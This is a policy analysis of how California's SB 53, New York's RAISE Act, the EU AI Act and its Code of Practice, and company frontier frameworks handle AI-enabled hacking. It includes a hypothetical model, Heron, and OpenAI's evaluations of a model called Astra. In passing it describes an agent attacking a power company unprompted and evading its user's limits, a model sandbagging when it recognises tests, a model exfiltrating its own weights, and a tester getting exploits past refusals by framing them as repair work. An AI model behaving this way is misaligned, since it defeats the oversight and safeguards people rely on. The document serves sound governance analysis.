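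The act's operative words are fairly clear on this point. The best argument the other way comes from its opening findings, which mention catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions, including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". The September analysis also describes state-sponsored attackers using models against power grids. But courts use findings mainly to interpret unclear words.

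The clause is much less clear about agents that criminals deploy. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a power company and leaves it to run overnight, the clause probably applies, because nobody oversaw the attack even though a human started it. If he instead checks in every two hours to choose the next machine to attack, his lawyer and the developer's lawyer could both argue that the oversight was meaningful. The act defines neither "meaningful" nor "cyberattack". One could argue that only oversight by someone trying to prevent harm should count, but the text refers only to human oversight, not to the human's motives. Oddly, this makes an attack less likely to count if the criminal supervises his agent closely.

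The clause on evading control might also cover the stray agent, if it got around limits its user had set. The clause would not cover a model that did exactly what the criminal asked, even if he had tricked it past the developer's safeguards, because the evasion would be his rather than the model's.

SB 53 excludes some risks from its definition of catastrophic risk, including those from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, such as an intelligence agency's use of a model for lawful hacking.

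The final wording leaves out assistance, which excludes more than the dual-use problem required. There were reasons to leave it out, since software companies want models that help with security work, the same help can serve an attacker, and the attacker is already committing a crime. But the act already required a material contribution from the developer and either a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 casualties, which would have kept ordinary programming help out. The drafters could also have borrowed "expert-level assistance" from the clause on weapons.

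The gap affects safeguards more than testing. To find out whether its model could attack a company unaided, a developer has to measure how well the model finds and exploits flaws, and the result also shows how much the model could help a human attacker. But the act then requires the developer to address only the risk of unsupervised attacks. Monitoring what agents do on the network would address that risk directly. The act mostly leaves developers to decide whether their models should refuse to write exploits for strangers.

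### Who SB 53 covers and what they must do

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, gives SB 53's effective date as January 1, 2026 and calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation.

Under the act, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer", and a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A small firm that downloads an open frontier model and retrains it on exploits is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing the firm itself has used or intends to use.

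A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things:

- how the developer sets and tests thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- what safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft;
- how it manages the risks of using models inside the company.

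The act leaves the thresholds to the developer, who decides how good at hacking a model has to be before it counts as dangerous. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Giving a model to another company mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so it does not trigger a public report. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during security evaluations of this kind.

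Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large frontier developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The September analysis shows that amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Smaller frontier developers must publish their reports and notify the state of serious incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

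A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. If it promises not to release any model that passes a certain hacking test and then releases one, the Attorney General can sue. The developer can avoid this by first changing the promise and publishing a justification. It is unclear whether the Attorney General could enforce a promise about helping human attackers, because the act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and such help probably doesn't count as one. A developer that falsely claimed in public to be keeping such a promise would have a weaker defense, because the act separately forbids misleading statements about compliance with a framework.

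Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is largely right, since the audits were dropped. The act does protect employees who work on these risks and report a danger, and this protection covers a frontier developer's smaller models as well as its frontier ones. But the maximum fine is small, at no more than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

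If the stray agent's developer is covered by the act, it must report the attack on the power company to the state within 15 days. It pays a fine only if it has also broken a duty, for instance by skipping a safeguard it promised in its framework. The act does not require it to pay for the damage. If the attack had caused $900 million in damage and hurt nobody, it would not have counted as catastrophic. The criminal's exploit alone does not require the developer to report anything.

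### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed it closely, but only after its legislature had passed a different bill.

That bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed in June 2025. It defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own conduct. It did not mention cyberattacks by name. The model's conduct had to involve "no meaningful human intervention" and had to be either a crime if a human did it or "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of such a crime".

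The stray agent fits this well, assuming that its break-in would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The criminal's model is harder to place. It aided a crime, but the bill also had a rule about harm by an "intervening human actor", and a person who asks for an exploit and then uses it is arguably one. Such harm counted against a developer only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The drafters may have been thinking mainly of people who build weapons, but the rule was still the most careful treatment in any of these texts of a developer's duties when someone else commits the attack.

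The bill prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but wanted changes. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The legislature then repealed the whole article and wrote a new one, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026).

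The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the cyber clause and the thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion. It has no ban on risky releases and no provisions on aiding and abetting or intervening human actors. The act therefore covers an agent that attacks on its own, but very probably not a model that a criminal uses in an attack. It also adopts California's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, but applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt.

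The main differences from California's law lie in how the state will run the scheme.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Registration of large developers | None | A disclosure statement naming major owners, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
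| Maximum fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Changes to the rules | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the legislature | The new office can make rules and consider further reporting duties |

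In the summer of 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) still gave the act's effective date as January 1, 2027. The new office's rulemaking power may matter more than the higher fines. The office cannot rewrite the definition of catastrophic risk, but it can consider additional reporting that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask developers how much their models help human attackers.

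### Computing power as a threshold

All these texts use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define which models they cover, though SB 1047 and New York's first bill also have a cost test. Newsom had criticized thresholds based on computing, but he signed SB 53, which has one. Its lighter duties may have made it more acceptable to him.

A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, but can't know how well the model will hack until it has trained and tested the model. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to consider what developers can know in advance, how simple a definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A threshold based on computing power meets all three criteria fairly well. According to the September analysis, progress in AI has come mostly from using more resources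 in training, so the most advanced models at any time tend to be those that took the most computing power to train. GAO could not find accepted criteria for assessing hacking ability even in 2026, so a legislature that wanted a capability threshold would have had little basis for defining one.

Critics of computing thresholds point first to specialised models. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the thresholds in the federal proposal, and Newsom objected to those in SB 1047. According to the findings in SB 53, models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Distillation can also transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one at a much lower cost. New York's first bill covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the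 final act has no such rule.

A training threshold also works poorly for hacking because it doesn't count the computing used to run a model. Withers points out that the strongest cyber capabilities need a great deal of computing for each run. An attacker with a modest model and a large budget for running it may be more dangerous than one with a frontier model and a small budget.

The threshold is a reasonable way to choose which companies must test their models, but a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The state laws mostly leave that second question to the developer's framework, but a developer below the threshold needs no framework and has no legal duty under these acts to consider whether its model is dangerous. The obvious fix would be a lower threshold for hacking, like the one Executive Order 14110 had for biology. That would be hard to write because models trained mainly on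 computer code are usually programming assistants.

The revenue test leaves another gap. A new company could raise billions from investors, train a model that hacks better than any other, and have almost no revenue. In both states it would only have to publish the basic report and notify the state of serious incidents. SB 53's earlier limit of $100 million in revenue would have covered some such companies sooner.

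Neither California nor New York lets an official change the threshold alone. The July draft of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General use regulations to update which developers were covered, but the final act calls only for yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first by January 1, 2027. New York's office will begin recommending changes in 2028.

### The federal challenge to state laws

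On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directs federal agencies to challenge such laws. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, as that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

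SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California and New York can both let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's. A single national law would save developers from filing similar documents in several states. But if Congress copied the definition the two states now share, the national law would probably not cover help for human attackers either.

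## The European Union's duty to assess and reduce the risk of cyber offence, 2024 to 2025

California and New York adopted a definition that leaves out help for human attackers, but the European Union covers such help through the AI Act of 2024 and a voluntary code of July 2025 that developers can follow to comply with the Act. EU law does not forbid building or selling a model that hacks well, but the developer of a very capable general-purpose model must find out how much the model could help an attacker and reduce the risk to a level the developer can justify.

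### What the AI Act says about hacking

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page reproduces the explanatory paragraph, placed before the Act's articles, that mentions "offensive cyber capabilities". The articles on general-purpose models do not mention hacking. The recital lists these capabilities among the risks that international work has identified, and refers to "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". It adds that a model's risk also depends on its autonomy, its access to tools and whether its guardrails can be removed. Recitals create no duty by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles.

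The articles use a broader term, systemic risk. The definition on the *Article 55* page covers a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to interests such as public safety and fundamental rights. The definition would not cover a model that helps one person break into a spouse's phone, but it would probably cover one that lets ordinary criminals attack hospitals in ten countries.

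Only developers of the most capable models have duties about systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out the argument that safeguards will make the model harmless, so a model that could write exploits stays in the class even if it refuses to.

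The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The American state laws give no official this power. The power partly meets Governor Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too. But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. Its guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech, however much computing power went into them. A model that could only find flaws in code would probably fall outside the rules for the same reason.

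The Commission also expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to change as capabilities increase, so a developer might one day show that its older model no longer belongs in the class, even though the model is still just as useful to criminals.

Article 55 gives the developers of these models four extra duties:

- to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
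- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models;
- to protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that developers should evaluate a model, especially before its first release, with internal or outside testers "as appropriate". The Act itself therefore does not require outside testers.

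### No ban and no high-risk listing

The Act bans some uses of AI outright, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. None of the bans concerns hacking, including the two added by an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, those two cover systems that generate intimate images without consent and systems that generate child abuse material.

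The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include hacking either. It covers areas such as hiring, education and policing, as well as safety components of critical infrastructure. A system that keeps a power grid stable can therefore count as high-risk and have to meet logging and registration requirements, while a system for attacking the grid is not listed.

This is understandable, because penetration testers use attack tools lawfully and criminals are unlikely to register theirs with the authorities. But it means that the Act controls offensive cyber capability almost entirely through the developer of the underlying model. If a small firm builds a penetration-testing agent on someone else's model, the agent's skill at hacking creates few duties for the firm under the Act. The model's developer has to anticipate that firms will build such agents.

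### The Code and its definition of cyber offence

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run. Developers may rely on an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The relevant code is the Safety and Security Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Signing it helps a developer demonstrate compliance but is not conclusive evidence of it.

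Cyber offence is one of four specified systemic risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. The others are attacks with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. The Code defines cyber offence as "Risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the damage an attack can do. The Code's examples are automating the discovery of vulnerabilities, generating exploits, using them in operations and scaling up attacks.

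A criminal who uses a model to write an exploit for a power company's software, and then breaks in himself, clearly fits this definition. The Code also sets no minimum for casualties or financial damage, so a developer cannot dismiss a scenario because it would cause only $900 million in damage.

The agent that attacks the same company without instructions fits less clearly under cyber offence, because "enabling" suggests that somebody wanted the attack. It fits better under loss of control, which the Code defines to include humans losing the ability to reliably direct a model, so the two risks together cover both attacks. The Code also lists "lawlessness" as a possible source of risk, meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have.

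The word "sophisticated" may cause more trouble, because a developer could argue that it excludes basic attacks, like most of the break-ins of summer 2026. That argument would be weak for a model that could try one simple attack on ten thousand companies in a night, because the Code includes scaling among its examples.

### One model through the Code's process

Suppose a company in Lyon plans a general-purpose model called Heron, which will later prove very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Before the main training run, the company estimates that Heron will need 4 × 10^25 operations, so it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission treats the start of that run as the start of the model's lifecycle, and the company must keep assessing systemic risk until the model is retired.

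The company next needs a safety framework, its written policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The Code requires it to have approved the framework within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework sets risk tiers, which for cyber offence must rest on measurable capabilities. The company writes three:

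- Tier 1: Heron finds familiar kinds of flaw in small programs.
- Tier 2: Heron finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes working exploits for them.
- Tier 3: Heron breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help.

For each tier, the framework describes the safeguards the company would need. It must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and set the points during development at which the company will run quick, usually automated, tests. In one of these tests, halfway through training, Heron writes exploits that the company had not expected for another year, so the company begins a deeper assessment early.

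Risk identification is simple here because signatories must treat cyber offence as a risk of every model that the Code covers. The company then writes scenarios, such as one in which a moderately skilled gang uses Heron to attack hospital software in several countries. The Code leaves the number and detail of these scenarios largely to the developer, although they affect every later step. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the attackers in the scenario could, so a company that describes only unskilled attackers has an easier test to meet.

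The analysis begins with information that does not depend on Heron, such as incident databases, interviews with experts and the abilities of rival models. The model evaluations come next, and the Code's requirements are most demanding here. The testers need access to the version of Heron with the fewest safeguards, since a refusal would hide what it can do. They must give it the tools and scaffolding that its future users are likely to have. They must also adjust the computing power it can use while running, which covers some of what a threshold based on training compute misses. The testers must guard against deception, including the possibility that Heron recognises a test and underperforms on purpose. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

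The developer must also have independent outsiders test Heron, with two exceptions. The first applies if Heron is no more dangerous than an earlier model whose risk the developer has already found acceptable, or than a model released before the Code. The second applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

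The outside team gets Heron most of the way through a simulated corporate network, but never to the end. The company uses this result and its scenarios to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, this estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

The company must now decide whether the risk is acceptable. Heron's test results put it in Tier 2 but close to Tier 3, and the Code requires a safety margin for errors such as testers failing to draw out a model's full ability. The company therefore concludes that it cannot release Heron as it stands. Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

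The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users at first. The company makes the public version refuse to write exploits for real software and gives a fuller version to forty security firms. Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing. Testers then try to bypass the safeguards, because the Code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attacks. One tester gets exploits out of the public version by presenting the work as a repair job. The company fixes this as well as it can, repeats the assessment and finds the remaining risk acceptable.

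The company must also protect Heron's weights, since a thief could run a copy without any safeguards. At a minimum, its security goal must cover insiders and outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good equipment. The Code counts the model itself as a possible insider threat, since it might copy its own weights out of the company's systems.

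The company must give the AI Office a Model Report on Heron by the day it releases the model. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report. In the full report, the company must explain why it found the risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must also include all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of Heron's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Under the Code, the company decides whether to release Heron and does not have to wait for the Office's approval.

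The process continues after release. The company must give outside evaluators free access to Heron, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. If the company later gives Heron a browser or lets it work for much longer on each task, and this materially changes what the model can do, the company must reassess the risk and update the report before users get the change. It must also reassess the risk and update the report after a serious incident, and report the incident separately. Otherwise, it must normally send the Office an updated report every six months while Heron is among its most capable models.

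### Military use, research and use inside the company

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, 2026). An agent that a contractor builds on Heron solely for an army's cyber unit is therefore outside the Act. The Act still covers Heron itself, because the exclusion refers to systems rather than models and the company also sells Heron to the public. A model built only for an intelligence agency would probably also be outside the Act because, although the exclusion does not mention models, the same article preserves the member states' powers over national security.

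The exclusions for research are harder to apply. One covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Another covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Taken literally, this second exclusion would exempt most of what Heron's developer did before release, but the Commission expects assessment from the start of training. The best way to reconcile the exclusion with that expectation is to apply the duties to models headed for the market and require their assessment to begin early. A university that trains a model purely to study how models learn to hack would be exempt.

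The exclusion for work before release does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Suppose the company tests Heron in what it believes is a closed simulation, but someone has left an internet connection open and Heron breaks into a real firm. The company could still claim the exclusion because it never meant to run a real-world test. The firm might reasonably answer that the conditions were real because Heron broke into its systems.

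Developers also use models in-house, often for a long time. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. California's SB 53 expressly covers the risks of in-house use, but the AI Act does not say whether it applies to such use. Pistillo concludes that it arguably does, unless the developer built and deployed the model solely for scientific research and development.

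Two Commission documents mostly support him, though neither binds the courts. The Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes an exception for purely internal processes but does not extend it to models with systemic risk. The dispute matters most for a model that is never released, because the Code covers a released model's whole life, including the months when only employees could use it. A developer that keeps its best hacking model for its own engineers, perhaps with few safeguards, has the strongest reason to argue that the Act does not apply.

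### Openly released weights

The AI Act gives open models a much smaller exemption than American export controls, which exempt published weights altogether. The developer of an ordinary open-source model does not have to write certain technical documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. If the company in Lyon posted Heron's weights publicly, it would still have to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. So would a Chinese or American company that made similar weights available for download in the EU.

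If the company publishes Heron's weights, it can't monitor what people ask the model on their own computers, and it can't recall the copies. It also can't count on refusals, because a user can retrain the model to stop refusing. The Code requires safeguards that suit the way a developer releases its model and are robust enough against such retraining, so the company would have to judge an openly released Heron almost as if it had no safeguards. The Code does not forbid publishing the weights of a Tier 2 model, but the company would find it hard to justify doing so under a framework that allows Tier 2 only with vetted access.

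The Code's security duty ends for any model whose developer publishes the weights, which makes sense because there is nothing left to steal. It also does not apply to a closed model that is less capable than at least one open model. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model when a better one is free. But one strong open release can lower the protection that the Code requires from other developers.

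The European Commission regards someone who downloads Heron and trains it further on exploits as a new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the further training must use more than a third of the original training computation. For Heron, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class and far more than it takes to retrain a model to stop refusing requests.

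The guide is only indicative, and the Commission could decide that a change that took little compute had significantly raised the systemic risk. It should be willing to do so, since safeguards can be the main thing that keeps a useful model from being dangerous. Even then, the duties would deter only people who care about complying. A criminal who modifies Heron for his own use faces the ordinary law on hacking and, in states that apply Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, perhaps the offence of adapting a program for crime.

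### Whether public tests can supply the evidence

The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations but does not name any. Developers already publish scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so these are an obvious source of evidence. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the benchmarks' content concerns the risks in the Code.

The researchers reviewed the public documents of five large developers, picked five benchmarks in common use, and added a newer one called Humanity's Last Exam. The six contained 194,955 questions. Experts took a sample of 597 and marked by hand which of the Code's capabilities and tendencies each question tested. The researchers then tried three language models on the same sample and used the one that agreed best with the experts to label the whole collection.

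Only 31 questions, fewer than two in every ten thousand, tested offensive cyber capabilities. To measure coverage of cyber offence as a whole, Prandi and colleagues added questions on related matters such as tool use, autonomy and lawlessness, for a total of 1,595, or 0.8%. Even this figure overstates the coverage, because 1,353 of those questions concerned lawlessness, and testing whether a model respects the law reveals little about whether it can break into a server.

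The study shows that a developer cannot rely on popular general benchmarks to assess cyber offence. It is not evidence that developers fail to test for hacking, because the researchers left out coding benchmarks, included no specialist hacking tests, and acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from outside groups. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of exploitation, so Heron's developer would learn far more from testing it on a simulated network than from asking it many more exam questions.

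*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) tries to improve the public evidence by testing 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted under the Code's four risks. It rewords each item in several ways and also places it in a simulated job, with documents, an earlier conversation and some pressure to finish the task. It does not count answers to the original wording, since a model may have memorised it. Counting only each model's worst answer to every item lowered the scores by 14 to 37 points, so a respectable average can hide bad answers that a persistent attacker would find.

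The published overview gives Anthropic's models 73.3 on cyber offence, OpenAI's 67.9, Google's 52.3 and Mistral's 10.2, where a higher score means safer. The project mainly measures how models respond to harmful requests, though a separate setting lets users add a general measure of capability. A model that is very good at hacking but always refuses can therefore score better than a mediocre one that always complies. The results help to assess safeguards but cannot replace the Code's tests of what a model can do without safeguards. Emmerson and colleagues say that their dashboard is not a complete measure of risk or legal compliance. Only 10 of the 21 users they surveyed felt they understood what a score does not represent.

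### Developers as their own examiners

An obvious criticism of the European scheme is that developers assess their own models. Emmerson and colleagues observe that companies typically choose which benchmarks to report and how to combine the results. Prandi and colleagues warn that testing heavily for well-understood problems can create a false sense of security about other problems. The Code gives developers even more discretion. Heron's developer wrote the scenarios, defined the tiers, chose the outside evaluators and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, while standing to earn money from the release.

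Defenders of the scheme can reply that the company was observed while doing this. Outsiders tested the model before release and could continue testing it afterwards. The AI Office received the framework, the results and random samples of the raw material, and the Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. They can add that someone has to test a model before release, and the developer has the staff, computing power and weights to do it. An official limit on hacking ability might have been worse, because GAO found that there is no accepted measure of that ability, and any fixed limit would soon have been out of date.

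The reply is fairly convincing about the tests. If Heron's developer had used weak scaffolding or ignored a bad result, an outside evaluator or an official with the samples would have a reasonable chance of noticing. The reply is much less convincing about the tiers. The Code requires a developer to justify where it sets its tiers, but it sets none itself that the Office could use for comparison. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore make opposite decisions about release and both comply with the Code.

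## Company thresholds that the laws rely on, 2023 to 2026

AI companies were writing capability tiers before any law required them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators adopted the format but left most of the content to the companies, so readers have to consult a developer's framework to find out how good at hacking its model must be before these laws affect its release.

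### Voluntary frameworks and legal ones

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two such documents, one voluntary and one written for legal compliance. OpenAI's voluntary document is its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on May 28, is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

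California can fine OpenAI for breaking its legal framework, but probably not for breaking its voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the top level, Critical, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The legal framework mainly covers released models, and it covers internal ones only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight. If OpenAI kept a Critical model in-house with weak safeguards, it would clearly break the Preparedness Framework but might not break the legal one.

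The legal framework takes its definition of cyber offence almost word for word from the EU Code, so it covers help for human attackers, which SB 53 very probably leaves out. If OpenAI broke a promise about such help, the EU's AI Office would have an easier case than California's Attorney General.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has no threshold for hacking. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. A model could therefore become far better at breaking into computers without crossing any of them. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, and addresses SB 53's lower limits in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers cyber offence in tiers. Anthropic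 published the framework on December 19, 2025, becoming the first major AI company to release its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Anthropic's voluntary promises have also weakened in general. It originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of its policy, dated February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That describes the problem fairly, and it is also a good argument for putting the threshold in a law that binds every company.

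### The thresholds side by side

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the cyber thresholds of the Forum's members as of February 13, 2026. Most of the companies test for these thresholds partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The table also includes Anthropic's later policy and OpenAI's newer tests.

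| Company and level | What a model must be able to do | Tests the company has cited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench, both since retired |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits alone, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, supervised attacks on real software |
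| Anthropic | February: greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. July: no cyber threshold in the voluntary policy, tiers in the legal one | CyberGym, Cybench, simulated networks |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Capture-the-flag exercises |
| Meta, Cyber 1 to 3 | Break into a well-protected company network unaided; exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can patch them; or cause widespread losses through scams | CyberSecEval 4, Cybench |
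| Microsoft, High | Help people of low to medium skill to carry out highly disruptive attacks | SecBench, a test of knowledge |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help beginners to find and exploit major flaws, or help experts to devise new attacks on well-protected targets | SecBench |

Heron, the imaginary model from Lyon, finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes exploits for them but cannot get all the way through a company network. OpenAI would rate it at least High. Meta would probably place it above its Cyber 2 threshold but not Cyber 1. Microsoft's rating would depend on whom the model helps, because Microsoft treats a model as Critical if it lets beginners exploit major flaws. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, requires the model to work without human help. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm Heron might cause, and Anthropic's voluntary policy would not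 require Anthropic to classify it. A law that referred to "critical" models without defining the term would therefore cover different models at different companies.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Scores for OpenAI's models had been rising quickly. On one capture-the-flag exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026. That model was apparently GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenAI extended its safeguards to GPT-5.4 in March, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.6 Sol, a later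 general-purpose model, as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had retired its older capture-the-flag set because recent models solved nearly all of it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into exploits. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high, because in one task Astra failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another from its training. The company then built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported.

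OpenAI's experts next had Astra attack a widely used browser and a widely used operating system. They monitored it for safety and checked the results but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took up to 12 hours.

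Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with every extra protection in place, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

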